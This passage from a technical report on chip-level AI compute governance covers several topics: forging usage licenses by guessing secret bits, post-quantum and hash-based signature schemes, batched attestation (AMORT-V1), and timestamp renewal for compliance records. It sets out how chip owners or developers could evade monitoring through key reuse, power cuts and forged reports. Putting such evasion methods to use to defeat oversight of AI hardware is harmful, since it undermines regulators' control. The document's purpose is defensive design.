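This is too optimistic if the block picks new positions for each attempt. On average the attacker knows 25 of the 50 bits, but sometimes it knows 33 or more. The attacker has a 1/2 chance of knowing each bit and guesses correctly half the time when it doesn't, so its chance of getting any one bit right is 3/4. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million. At one attempt per second, forging a license would take about 20 days on average.

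However, the attacker would probably know less than half of the bits, because some positions come up in more than one license. After 100 licenses, the expected share of known bits is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. The attacker would then have about a 70% chance of getting each bit right, and forging a license would take about two years.

| Share of bits known | Petrie's method | New positions for each attempt |
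|---|---|---|
| 50% (worst case) | 1 year | 20 days |
| 39% (expected after 100 licenses) | 42 years | 2 years |

The last column assumes that the bits and positions are truly random, that the attacker has saved every license, and that each attempt takes one second in total. Petrie proposes a one-second delay for generating a nonce and another for checking a license. If an attacker had to wait for both, it could save time by submitting guesses only when it knew unusually many of the bits. In the worst case, it would then need about 26 days instead of 20.

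The block must also pick new positions after every wrong guess. Otherwise, an attacker who knew half of the bits could keep requesting nonces until one left at most 13 bits unknown, which would take about 36 minutes on average. The attacker could then try every combination of those bits, succeeding after about an hour and a half in total.

These times are for one block. If a chip has 10,000 blocks and the attacker guesses at all of them at once, the last block to unlock takes much longer than the average one. Unlocking every block would take about 200 days in the worst case, assuming blocks keep their allowance while they wait, and would give the attacker about a month of use. A smuggler who had never seen a license for the chip would need about 36 million years to unlock a single block. A quantum computer wouldn't speed this up, because the only way to test a guess is to submit it to the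 block and wait.

A designer could easily add a large security margin. If each license revealed 80 bits of a 16,000-bit secret, 100 licenses would still reveal at most half of it, but forging a license would take more than 300 years. Storage is a bigger problem, since even the original 10,000-bit version requires the authorizer to keep 12.5 terabytes of secrets for a million chips.

### Where shared secrets are useful

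Shared secrets work well for usage licenses because only the chip needs to verify that a license is genuine. It doesn't matter that the authorizer could forge one, since it can already issue as many as it likes. The main risks are that someone extracts the chip's secrets or steals the authorizer's copy. Timed location checks also work well with MACs if the regulator trusts whoever runs the landmarks.

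Whether MACs can replace signatures on chip reports depends on who has to believe the reports. Ansari considers four settings: domestic regulation, agreements between two countries, treaties among many, and self-regulation by industry. A domestic regulator or a company checking its own chips can rely on MACs for routine monitoring. Two rival countries could use them to decide where to inspect, but not to prove a violation to anyone else. A treaty with many members could use separate keys or delayed release, though both require the members to collect reports as they arrive. Neither method helps a court or a new member that has to judge a report years later.

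MACs are poorly suited to firmware updates because the manufacturer would have to compute a separate one for every chip, and an owner who extracted a chip's key could load any firmware onto that chip. With signatures, the chip needs only a public key, so there is no secret to extract. Even a regime that used MACs for all its daily messages would therefore need a signature scheme that survives a public-key break.

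## Replacing signatures with hash-based signatures

A hash-based signature is a digital signature whose security depends only on a hash function, so it remains secure even if RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are broken. The drawbacks are large signatures, slow signing or, in the oldest schemes, a private key that can sign only a limited number of messages.

### How a one-time signature works

The basic component is a key that can safely sign one message. Cooper, Apon and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes*, explain the usual method. In a toy version, the message is a single digit from 0 to 3:

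1. The signer picks two secret random numbers, x and y, and hashes each of them three times. The two results are the public key.
2. To sign the digit 1, the signer reveals x hashed once. The verifier hashes that value twice more and compares it with the public key.
3. The signer also uses y to sign a checksum, which is 3 minus the digit. Here the checksum is 2, so the signer reveals y hashed twice.

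Without the checksum, anyone could forge a signature on 2 by hashing the first value once more. A forger also has to lower the checksum from 2 to 1, which requires reversing the hash function.

Suppose the signer now uses the same key to sign the digit 3. The checksum is 0, so the signer reveals y itself. A forger who has both signatures knows y and the hash of x, and can hash each of them once to sign the digit 2, which the signer never signed.

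A real one-time key works the same way with more digits. One common version splits a SHA-256 fingerprint into 32 digits from 0 to 255 and adds two checksum digits. If the key is reused, the forger looks for a message whose digits can all be signed using the revealed values. Cooper and colleagues describe this search as computationally feasible. To forge a usage license, the forger could keep changing an unimportant field, such as the license ID, until the license met this condition.

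### Many keys under one root

LMS (Leighton-Micali Signatures) and XMSS (eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme) combine many one-time keys into one long-term key. The signer generates the one-time keys, builds a Merkle tree over their public halves, and publishes the root. Each signature includes the one-time key's number, the one-time signature, and the path linking that key to the root.

With 2^20 keys, an LMS signature can be as short as 1,772 bytes: 34 values for the digits and 20 fingerprints for the path, each 32 bytes long, plus 44 bytes of other data. The public key is under 64 bytes, so it fits easily in a chip's fuses or read-only memory.

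The tree's size sets the signer's budget:

| Signatures in the tree | One a second | One a minute | One an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 (1,024) | 17 minutes | 17 hours | 43 days |
| 2^20 (about 1 million) | 12 days | 2 years | 120 years |
| 2^25 (about 34 million) | 1 year | 64 years | 3,800 years |

A larger tree takes longer to create, because the signer must compute every one-time key to find the root. At the hashing speed NIST gives for one core of an older server processor, a 2^20 tree of the kind above would take about 14 minutes and a 2^25 tree about seven and a half hours. A signer who needs more signatures can use two levels of trees, signing the roots of the lower trees with keys from the top tree. Two levels of 2^20-key trees would last about 35,000 years at one signature a second, but each message would need two one-time signatures.

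### How a signer reuses a key by accident

The signer must remember which one-time keys it has used. Cryptographers call this record the state, and LMS and XMSS "stateful" schemes. Wiggers, Bashiri and colleagues (2026), in *Hash-Based Signatures*, list several ways the record can go wrong:

- **Power loss.** The signer uses key 500 and releases the signature while the note "500 used" is still waiting in a temporary cache. The power fails, and after restarting the signer uses key 500 again.
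- **Backups.** An operator restores Monday's backup on Thursday, and the signer repeats every key it used in between.
- **Copies.** Someone clones a virtual machine that holds the private key, and both copies sign with the next key in line.

A signer can reduce the risk of reusing a key by reserving keys in blocks. It marks the next 64 keys as used and saves that record before signing with any of them. A power failure may then waste up to 64 keys, but the signer won't use any key twice. For firmware, Wiggers and colleagues suggest tying keys to version numbers, so that version 37 always uses key 37 and the manufacturer never issues two different images as version 37.

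Each signature shows which key made it, so a regulator who had every signature could tell if a key had been used twice. But a forger would have no reason to hand over both signatures.

### NIST's rules for stateful schemes

SP 800-208, the US government's standard for LMS and XMSS (Cooper et al.), states that these schemes aren't suitable for general use. It recommends them for equipment that needs post-quantum signatures soon, will last a long time, and has a signature check that can't practically be changed later. AI chips and their firmware checks fit this description well.

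The standard's main requirements apply to the signer:

- A single LMS tree must have 2^5, 2^10, 2^15, 2^20 or 2^25 keys, and a single XMSS tree 2^10, 2^16 or 2^20.
- The signer must create keys and signatures inside a validated hardware module with strong physical protection (Level 3 or higher on the federal scale).
- The module must never export the private key, even in encrypted form.
- Before it releases a signature or accepts another request, the module must save the number of the next unused key in permanent memory.

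The ban on export prevents accidents with backups, but the key is lost if the module fails. Wiggers and colleagues note that keys may have to last 10 to 20 years or more, while the devices that hold them typically last 5 to 10. The standard describes two solutions. Chips can accept signatures that match any of several public keys, with each private key held in a different module, or a top tree in one module can sign the roots of lower trees in others. In the standard's example, an organization that needs 10,000 signatures creates 20 lower trees of 1,024 keys and puts ten in each of two modules, so either module could produce all the signatures.

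In *Update on SP 800-208*, Moody (2024) announced that NIST would revise the standard to allow export with safeguards. *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (ICMC, 2026), a summary of a conference talk in April, indicates that the revision was still under way.

### SLH-DSA, which needs no state

SLH-DSA, which NIST standardized in 2024, avoids the problem by using an enormous number of keys. Its smallest version has 2^63 leaves, and the signer uses a hash of the message to choose one. Each leaf can safely sign a few different messages, so an occasional repeat does no harm. The signer doesn't need to record which leaves it has used and can copy the private key like any other.

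The drawback is that SLH-DSA signatures are large and slow to make. The shortest is 7,856 bytes, more than four times the size of the LMS signature above, and takes about 0.2 seconds to make. Checking one is much faster. *SLH-DSA parameter sets*, a discussion on a public cryptography forum, reports that a security processor with special hashing circuits checked one in about 0.6 milliseconds.

NIST is also working on versions with smaller signatures for keys that sign less often. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) proposed six in April, each limited to 2^24 signatures per key, enough to sign once a minute for about 32 years. Comments closed in June, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. Signatures in the draft take 3,856, 7,752 or 14,944 bytes, depending on the security level, according to *An implementation optimization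 for SP800-230 and different parameter sets* (Fluhrer, 2026).

These versions save space by requiring more computation from the signer. Based on Fluhrer's counts, the smallest needs about 1.5 billion hashes per signature, or 307 million if the signer stores 4 kilobytes of intermediate results. On the same server core, signing would take more than two minutes, or about half a minute with the stored results.

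Going over the limit is also less dangerous than reusing an LMS key. Fluhrer calculates that a signer could make about 160 million signatures with the smallest version, more than nine times the limit, before security fell to 112 bits. The signer therefore needs only a rough count, whereas an LMS signer must avoid reusing a key even once.

In the discussion of Moody's announcement, Simo Sorce of Red Hat asked why anyone would improve LMS now that SLH-DSA exists. Jeff Andersen replied that the NSA's approved suite excludes stateless hash-based schemes. The suite allows LMS and XMSS for firmware, as well as ML-DSA, so a company that sells chips for US national security systems has to choose among those three.

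ML-DSA signs in a fraction of a millisecond and needs no state. But its security depends on how hard it is to find short solutions to certain equations over lattices (Zhu and Liu, 2026, *A survey of post-quantum cryptographic chips*). Anthropic's doubts about lattices therefore apply to it.

### Why licenses are easier than attestation

An authorizer can sign every usage license in one guarded building, with trained staff and a validated module. The chips only check signatures, which doesn't require them to keep any state. D'Onghia and Lioy make the same point about secure boot, where the company that signs the firmware has to manage the keys.

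In attestation, every chip has to sign. A chip that reports hourly for five years needs about 44,000 signatures, which fits in an XMSS tree with 2^16 leaves. A chip that reports every minute needs 2.6 million, which requires a tree with 2^25 leaves or two levels of trees. Either the chip's small security processor would have to build that tree, or the factory would have to build it and install the secrets on the chip.

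The chip's owner also has a motive to corrupt the record of which one-time keys have been used. The owner could cut the chip's power at chosen moments or restore old memory contents until the chip used a key twice. That would let the owner forge the chip's reports without breaking any cryptography. A counter that the owner couldn't reset or turn back would prevent this, but a chip may have too few spare fuses to store one.

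Even with a perfect counter, the owner could request reports until the keys ran out. At one request a second, a tree of 2^16 keys would last about 18 hours. The chip could then never attest again, and the owner would have an excuse for the missing reports.

### One signature for a million licenses

An authorizer that signed one license a week for each of a million chips would use up even a 2^25 tree in about eight months. It can avoid this by signing in batches:

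1. The authorizer writes a million licenses, each with a chip's ID, a license ID and an allowance.
2. It hashes them into a Merkle tree. A million licenses need 20 levels.
3. It signs the root once.
4. It sends each chip its own license, the 20 fingerprints that link the license to the root, and the signature.
5. The chip recomputes the root from its license and the fingerprints, then checks the signature on the root.

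The fingerprints add 640 bytes per chip. At one batch a week, a tree of only 1,024 one-time keys would last almost 20 years.

| Signature on the root | Signature plus proof, per chip | One core's time to sign a million licenses separately | Time to sign the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLH-DSA, smallest current version | 8,496 bytes | 2.3 days | 0.2 seconds |
| SLH-DSA, smallest draft version | 4,496 bytes | 11 months | Half a minute |
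| ML-DSA, smallest version | 3,060 bytes | A few minutes | Under a millisecond |

Batching therefore makes the slow draft version of SLH-DSA practical. IETF's *SLH-DSA-MTL-DNSSEC* (2026), a draft for signing internet address records, uses a similar method with full and condensed signatures. In a licensing scheme, a chip that had already checked this week's root could likewise accept later licenses from the same batch with only the 640-byte proof.

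Batching has a security drawback, because a module that signs a root can't check which licenses the root covers. A corrupt employee could slip one unauthorized license in among a million. A second team should recompute the root from the list of licenses before anyone approves the signature.

Licenses are harder to batch in Petrie's off-switch design. Its blocks generate new nonces whenever the chip powers on, so the authorizer can't prepare licenses in advance. The authorizer could instead collect nonces and sign one root a minute, but a chip that restarted would then wait up to a minute or so for its license. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each requested licenses at once, every block would need 34 fingerprints, or 1,088 bytes.

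The checking circuits would be larger too. The hashing unit in the fast SLH-DSA check has about 57,600 gates, six times as many as the elliptic-curve circuit in one of Petrie's blocks. A slower unit could be smaller. Sharing one unit among all the blocks would save space, but an attacker could then defeat every block by tampering with that unit.

### AMORT-V1: signing checkpoints instead of reports

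Batching can also help with attestation. In November 2026, Das and colleagues tested this on industrial controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. Their protocol, AMORT-V1, uses MACs, which take little compute, for individual reports and signatures only for periodic checkpoints.

An earlier study by the same group showed why this might be necessary. Hash-based signing took 88% to 99% of each attestation's time. With stateful schemes, the signer also had to save its state before releasing each signature, and its storage could complete only 217 such writes a second. That rate is enough for one device but not for a server that signs for thousands of devices.

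In AMORT-V1, a device and a central server agree on a MAC key using ML-KEM. The device sends 83-byte reports, each with an ordinary MAC for the server and a TESLA-style MAC whose key the device reveals after the next checkpoint. The server puts the reports in a Merkle tree. At each checkpoint, it signs the tree's root along with a hash of the previous checkpoint and a summary of each device's reports.

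Das and colleagues used seven Raspberry Pi 5 computers, five of them running OpenPLC, an open-source industrial controller. On the server, checking a MAC and adding a report to the tree took less than 3 microseconds. An ML-DSA signature took 255 microseconds, saving a checkpoint to permanent storage 4.2 milliseconds, and a signature with a fast version of SLH-DSA 31.5 milliseconds. The savings come from spreading the slow steps over many reports:

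| Checkpoint method | Cost per report, checkpoint after every report | Cost per report, checkpoint after 4,096 reports | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA, no permanent record | 306 microseconds | 3.4 microseconds | 90-fold |
| ML-DSA, permanent record | 4,354 microseconds | 5.0 microseconds | 878-fold |
| SLH-DSA, permanent record | 36,200 microseconds | 12.2 microseconds | 2,979-fold |

With ML-DSA, writing to storage took about 94% of the time for a checkpoint, so the 878-fold figure mostly reflects saving data less often. A designer who switched to a faster signature but still saved every report separately would gain little.

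The drawback is that an omitted report can stay hidden until the next checkpoint. If 10,000 AI chips each reported once an hour, 4,096 reports would take about 25 minutes to arrive, a delay that seems acceptable for most governance purposes. In tests with deliberately omitted reports, the next checkpoint exposed every omission.

With 10,000 simulated devices, the server still needed only about 6 microseconds per report, and each checkpoint grew to 550 kilobytes. Reporting never made a controller miss its 10-millisecond deadline in 210,000 cycles. The protocol rejected all 27 kinds of attack that Das and colleagues prepared.

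Measuring the software took far longer than authenticating the result. Hashing a full 355-megabyte OpenPLC installation took 0.4 seconds from memory and more than 8 seconds from disk. A mechanism that repeatedly hashed an AI model's weights would have the same delay on a larger scale, and checkpoints wouldn't reduce it.

### What carries over to AI chips

The arithmetic should carry over, since MACs and hashes take little computation on almost any processor. The division of labor should carry over too, with the server signing and the chip never having to manage a stateful signing key.

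The threat model is much less suitable. Das and colleagues exclude physical key extraction, compromise of the measurement software, changes to memory after a measurement, and attacks that flood the system with traffic, but an AI chip's owner could attempt all four. Nobody has shown that the protocol works on a GPU's security processor, or against an owner who wants it to fail.

A device that restarts with a new session loses any reports the server hasn't yet committed. In one test, two interrupted sessions lost 22 and 34 reports. The protocol makes the loss visible and can flag a device that restarts too often, but an owner who cut the power just before each checkpoint could still destroy evidence and blame an unreliable electricity supply. A regulator would need a rule for how many gaps to tolerate.

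A device can instead continue its old session by keeping a counter in a trusted platform module. But the module's memory wears out. Das and colleagues assume it lasts 500,000 writes, which one write a second would exhaust in six days. To last ten years at one report a second, the device has to reserve at least 631 report numbers with each write.

AMORT-V1 also depends on lattices, even if the server signs its checkpoints with SLH-DSA. Anyone who broke ML-KEM could recover a device's MAC key from a recorded session and forge reports to the server. The record that opens each session carries an ML-DSA signature, which is also lattice-based. A designer who wanted to rely only on hash functions could install a shared secret at the factory and use SLH-DSA to sign both the checkpoints and the opening records, but Das and colleagues didn't test that version.

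If governments don't trust the server, the chip can do some of the signing. Das and colleagues describe another option, in which the device builds a Merkle tree of its own reports and signs the root with ML-DSA. A chip that reported every minute could sign once an hour, which would give outsiders proof without delayed keys.

### Choosing a scheme

These choices assume that enrollment and firmware checks are already safe from a public-key break.

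| Message | Signer | Frequency | Transferable proof needed? | Suitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Manufacturer, at one guarded site | A few times a year | Useful for audits | LMS or XMSS with strict state control; SLH-DSA where the buyer's rules allow it |
| Scheduled usage licenses | Authorizer, at one guarded site | One batch a week | Rarely | SLH-DSA on a Merkle root, or a MAC for each chip |
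| Licenses for chips that have just restarted | Authorizer | One batch a minute | Rarely | SLH-DSA on a Merkle root, or ML-DSA if chips can't wait |
| Chip certificates | Manufacturer | One batch per production run | Yes | SLH-DSA on a Merkle root |
| Log tree heads | Log operator | Hourly | Yes | SLH-DSA |
| Routine reports to one regulator | Every chip | Every minute | No | MACs |
| Routine reports to several governments | Every chip | Every minute | Yes | MACs with delayed keys and signed checkpoints, or an hourly ML-DSA signature from the chip |
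| Occasional report for a court or treaty body | One chip | A few times a year | Yes | SLH-DSA, or ML-DSA if the chip is too slow |

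## Keeping old compliance records credible

A digital signature is good evidence only while nobody except the signer could have made it. Someone who checks a 2026 signature in 2034 does the same calculation with the same public key as on the day of signing, and can't tell from the result whether the signature is the original or was forged a week earlier. A forger can also put any date in the record. Security writers call this threat "trust now, forge later".

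### Two reports on one training run

Suppose training runs above 10^26 operations need a safety review. On December 10, 2026, a developer signs a report stating that its latest run used 2 × 10^26 operations, and its national regulator files the report without noticing that no review took place. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography break in 2032. When a treaty body investigates the run in 2034, the developer has two new ways to defend itself.

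The developer can invent a clean history by producing another report, also dated December 10, 2026, that gives the total as 4 × 10^25. It could always sign such a report, because it holds its own private key. Before 2032 it couldn't forge the signatures on the records that should accompany the report, such as the regulator's receipt, the chips' attestation reports and a timestamp from an outside company, but now it can.

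A dishonest developer can also disown the genuine report by claiming that the regulator or a rival forged it after 2032. An honest developer that someone had framed would make the same claim.

What the treaty body could conclude depends on what else someone kept:

| Evidence for the 2 × 10^26 report | What a court or treaty body could conclude in 2034 |
|---|---|
| The developer's signature alone | Nothing about who signed the report or when |
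| An ordinary 2026 timestamp, signed with RSA or an elliptic curve | Nothing more, unless independent records confirm the timestamp |
| A hash of the signed report, published in several independent places in 2026 | The signed report existed in 2026, when only someone with the developer's key could have signed it |
| A 2026 timestamp, renewed with a post-quantum signature in 2030 | The same, if nobody could forge the original timestamp by 2030 |
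| A post-quantum signature added in 2033 | The report existed in 2033 |

None of this evidence shows that the reported figure was right, but a developer would struggle to dispute its own admission.

### Ordinary timestamps

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out the usual procedure. The regulator hashes the signed report and sends only the hash to a timestamping authority, which never sees the report itself. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs all three with a key it uses only for timestamps, and returns them as a token.

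If someone obtains the authority's private key, nobody can trust any token signed with it, including old ones. Adams and colleagues suggest keeping an audit trail of every token or getting tokens from two authorities. After a general break, a second authority that also uses RSA or an elliptic curve is little help. An audit trail still works if outsiders hold copies, because a token forged in 2033 won't appear in a list that a library received in 2026.

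Retiring the key early doesn't solve the problem either. Under RFC 3161, if an authority retires an uncompromised key and records the reason, the tokens it signed before then with that key remain valid. After a break, an adversary could compute the retired key and sign a token dated before its retirement, and software that followed the rule would accept it.

### Published hashes

A hash printed in a 2026 newspaper needs no signature, since a forger can't change the copies in libraries. But the hash must cover the developer's signature as well as the report. Otherwise it shows only that somebody had written the report by 2026, and the developer could claim that the regulator wrote it and forged the signature later.

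A developer might also prepare for a dispute by signing two versions of a report in 2026, publishing hashes of both, and later revealing only the convenient one. The regulator can guard against this by numbering each required report and accepting only one deposit per number. If two signed versions with 2026 deposits still turn up, they show that the developer signed contradictory reports.

### Renewing a timestamp

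A custodian, meaning whoever looks after the records, can keep an ordinary timestamp useful by having a new one cover it before the old one becomes forgeable. Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, standardized this as RFC 4998. They had in mind documents that people must keep for 30 years or more, longer than anyone can count on a signature algorithm. In the example, renewal works like this:

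1. In 2026 the regulator gets a timestamp on the signed report from an authority that uses P-384.
2. In 2030 it hashes that timestamp and gets a new one on the hash, from an authority that uses a post-quantum signature. The certificates behind the new signature must be post-quantum too.
3. It stores both timestamps in order, with the certificates and revocation records that a verifier will need to check them.
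4. In 2034 the treaty body checks the 2030 timestamp, which is still secure. It shows that the 2026 timestamp existed in 2030, when nobody could forge P-384 signatures. The 2026 date is therefore reliable, and so is the signature that the timestamp covers.

Each timestamp must still have been secure when the next one covered it, and the latest must be secure when someone checks the record. The custodian therefore only has to watch the latest timestamp for signs of weakness.

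Gondrom and colleagues call this timestamp renewal. It is enough when the signature algorithm is the weak part, as in a public-key break. The custodian doesn't have to open the original documents, and one new signature can cover many timestamps if they are combined in a Merkle tree. Ten years of daily timestamps, about 3,650 in total, fit in a tree with 12 levels.

If the hash function is weakening, the custodian must hash the documents again, because someone might be able to make a different report that matches the old fingerprint. A new signature over that fingerprint would then cover both reports. This procedure, hash-tree renewal, has more steps:

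1. Choose a hash function that is still secure.
2. Use it to hash each original document.
3. Use it to hash all the earlier timestamps for that document.
4. Join the two fingerprints and hash the result, which ties the document to its history.
5. Build a new Merkle tree from these results and get a timestamp on its root.

Software for both procedures already exists. Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documents functions for them in a widely used open-source library.

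### Why signing again after the break is too late

Suppose the regulator does nothing until 2033 and then signs its whole archive with ML-DSA. The new signatures make any later changes to the files detectable. But a forger could have made any of those files in 2032, so the signatures can't show which ones existed before then.

A new signature from the developer would be more useful, because the developer would be confirming the figure by signing the 2 × 10^26 report again in 2033. A developer that planned to deny the report would refuse, so a regulator could ask every developer to re-sign its old reports while relations are good and no dispute is expected.

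### When nobody knows the date of the break

The example assumes that everyone learns of the break as soon as it happens. A government or company might instead keep it secret for years, and a renewal that seemed early enough would turn out to have been too late. The outcome depends on when somebody could first forge the signatures:

| First forgery possible | What a hash published in 2026 shows | What a renewal in 2030 shows |
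|---|---|---|
| 2032 | The signature is genuine and dates from 2026 | The same |
| 2029, in secret | The signature is genuine and dates from 2026 | The file existed by 2030, but someone could have forged it in 2029 |
| 2025, in secret | The file existed in 2026, but someone could have forged the signature | The file existed by 2030 |

Early deposit is therefore more valuable than a well-timed renewal. It has some value even in the case in the last row, because a forger would have had to prepare the false report eight years before the dispute. A court could also ask who had the secret capability to forge a report, and a developer accusing a small rival would have to explain how the rival got a capability that only a state was likely to have.

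A secret break of this kind may already have happened. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspects that the NSA has known for at least a decade of an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves, partly because the agency left P-256 off its approved list in 2015. This is speculation, and Britain's Ollie Whitehouse weakened the case for it by calling the discovery new. However, Martin reports that Whitehouse's agency learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say what the NSA knew.

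Official guidance may not establish when P-256 signatures stopped being reliable either. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA tells operators in its December guidance to find and remove several algorithms, but doesn't say there that anyone has broken or weakened them. A court in 2034 might have to decide the date itself.

Gondrom and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommend keeping at least two sets of timestamps for each record. The sets should use different hash functions and come from authorities that use different signature algorithms. A custodian starting now could use ML-DSA for one set and SLH-DSA for the other, so that a weakness in lattice mathematics would leave the SLH-DSA set intact.

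### The custodian's job

The custodian shouldn't be the developer, and a regulator that might one day be a party to the dispute is not ideal either. A national archive or a body that several governments run together would be more convincing. CENSUS's *Digitally signed documents in the quantum era*, from a security company that builds such systems, recommends finding the signatures that still validate, reconstructing the evidence behind them, combining the records and renewing that evidence before its cryptography weakens. For chip governance, this could mean:

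1. **Choose the records.** These should include signed compute reports, attestation reports, licenses, inspection notes and meter readings. Proofs of training belong here as well, since some kinds become forgeable after a break. Unsigned records are worth depositing too, because a hash can fix their date just as well.
2. **Add what a later verifier will need.** This includes certificates, revocation answers, lists of approved firmware and the manufacturer's register of chip keys. It also helps to record which algorithms experts considered safe at the time. RFC 4998 has a place for this, with 1,024-bit RSA "valid until 2008" among its examples.
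3. **Build one Merkle tree a day.** Each report should share a branch with its signature and certificates, so that the custodian can later prove that they belong together and that nothing else was in the group. If the custodian later has to delete one record, it can still prove the others.
4. **Deposit the root the same day.** As with log roots, copies should go to several independent places, such as archives in different countries, the offices of rival governments and a printed newspaper. Each should record the date of receipt in some way that doesn't rely on a breakable signature.
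5. **Give each submitter its proof.** A developer or regulator that holds the path from its record to the root doesn't depend on the custodian's honesty later.
6. **Renew on a schedule and after warnings.** Once a year is a reasonable interval, because one signature can cover the whole archive. A credible warning should trigger a renewal within days. For anyone holding timestamps based on 256-bit curves, the warnings of December 2026 are reason enough to renew now.

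Archives hold many older signatures that nobody deposited when they were made. A custodian can still add them to the next tree. Depositing them late can't prove their original dates, but it does show that they weren't forged after the deposit.

### Depositing confidential records

Developers won't want to hand over training records, but the custodian needs only hashes of them. As with entries in a shared log, the developer should add a random 256-bit value to each record before hashing it, so that outsiders can't guess the contents. Without this value, outsiders could easily guess an unsigned report on a standard form, since a total given to three significant figures has only 2,700 possible values between 10^24 and 10^27.

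Each deposit needs a new random value. Adams and colleagues point out that two timestamps with the same fingerprint probably cover the same data. A rival could use this to learn, for example, that a developer had filed the same report in two countries.

A deposited hash proves nothing without its random value, so a developer with something to hide might claim to have lost that value. The regulator should keep a copy of the value, or a third party should hold one under seal. If only the developer may see a record, the rules could treat losing its random value as a failure to report.

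Depositing encrypted records is risky because, as Gondrom and colleagues warn, someone may be able to choose a different key or algorithm that decrypts the same file into different text. The timestamp would then prove that the encrypted file existed, but not what it said. Depositing a hash of the unencrypted report and its random value avoids this problem.

Hash-only deposits make hash-tree renewal harder because the custodian doesn't have the documents. It would have to ask every developer to hash its files again, including any developer that would prefer its records to lose their value as evidence. If developers deposit two hashes of each file from the start, one made with SHA-256 and one with SHA3-256, the custodian is much less likely to need to ask, because the two hash functions have different internal designs.

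### Guidance and legal practice in 2025 and 2026

European practice is the most developed. According to Encryption Consulting, the EU's electronic identity rules, eIDAS 2.0, give a "qualified" electronic signature the same legal weight as a handwritten one. EU law also presumes that the date on a qualified timestamp is accurate. If a court kept applying that presumption after public-key cryptography broke, it would help forgers.

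Identigate's *Post-Quantum eIDAS Signatures* (2026) describes four levels of signature defined by ETSI, the European standards body. The basic level is a signature alone, and the next adds a timestamp. The long-term level adds the certificates and revocation data, and the highest level, B-LTA, adds an archive timestamp over everything. Identigate, which sells signing services, argues that a login signature only has to be unbreakable when it is checked, but that long-term signatures are already exposed. The signature on a compute report is long-term, because someone may need to check it again years later.

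The Cloud Security Alliance advises organizations to identify documents they must keep long-term and extend their signatures to B-LTA, which adds an archive timestamp. It says the timestamp keeps a signature valid even if the signing algorithm expires, but this is true only if the timestamp itself stays secure. An archive timestamp that used P-256 would fail along with the signature it protected, unless the custodian had renewed it.

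On December 3, 2026, NIST called for a new look at how long today's algorithms will last, and Soghoian reports that the agency plans to publish a faster schedule for retiring them. Britain has kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Meeting these deadlines won't repair existing signatures, so custodians also need to renew those signatures by the same dates.

Some people doubt that courts need this machinery. In an April 2026 discussion among users of the encryption program GnuPG, its lead developer, Werner Koch, argued that post-quantum signatures weren't needed yet because the claimed threat was to stored secrets. Bohm (2026), in *Plans for Post-Quantum Cryptography in GnuPG*, replied that someone could later forge a signature on a contract and claim it was signed 25 years earlier. Hansen (2026), in the same discussion, said this was not a serious threat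 because a lawyer would point out that nothing else in the historical record supports the contract, demand access to the other side's computers, and tell the court that anyone can now forge the signature.

Hansen is probably right about most forged contracts, which would lack the emails, payments and witnesses that a real one leaves behind. But a guilty developer could use the same argument to disown a genuine report, and the court would again have to rely on other records. A treaty body needs hashes deposited in advance much more than a domestic court does, because the court can order the developer to hand over its computers, while a treaty body usually can't search a company in a country that refuses to cooperate.
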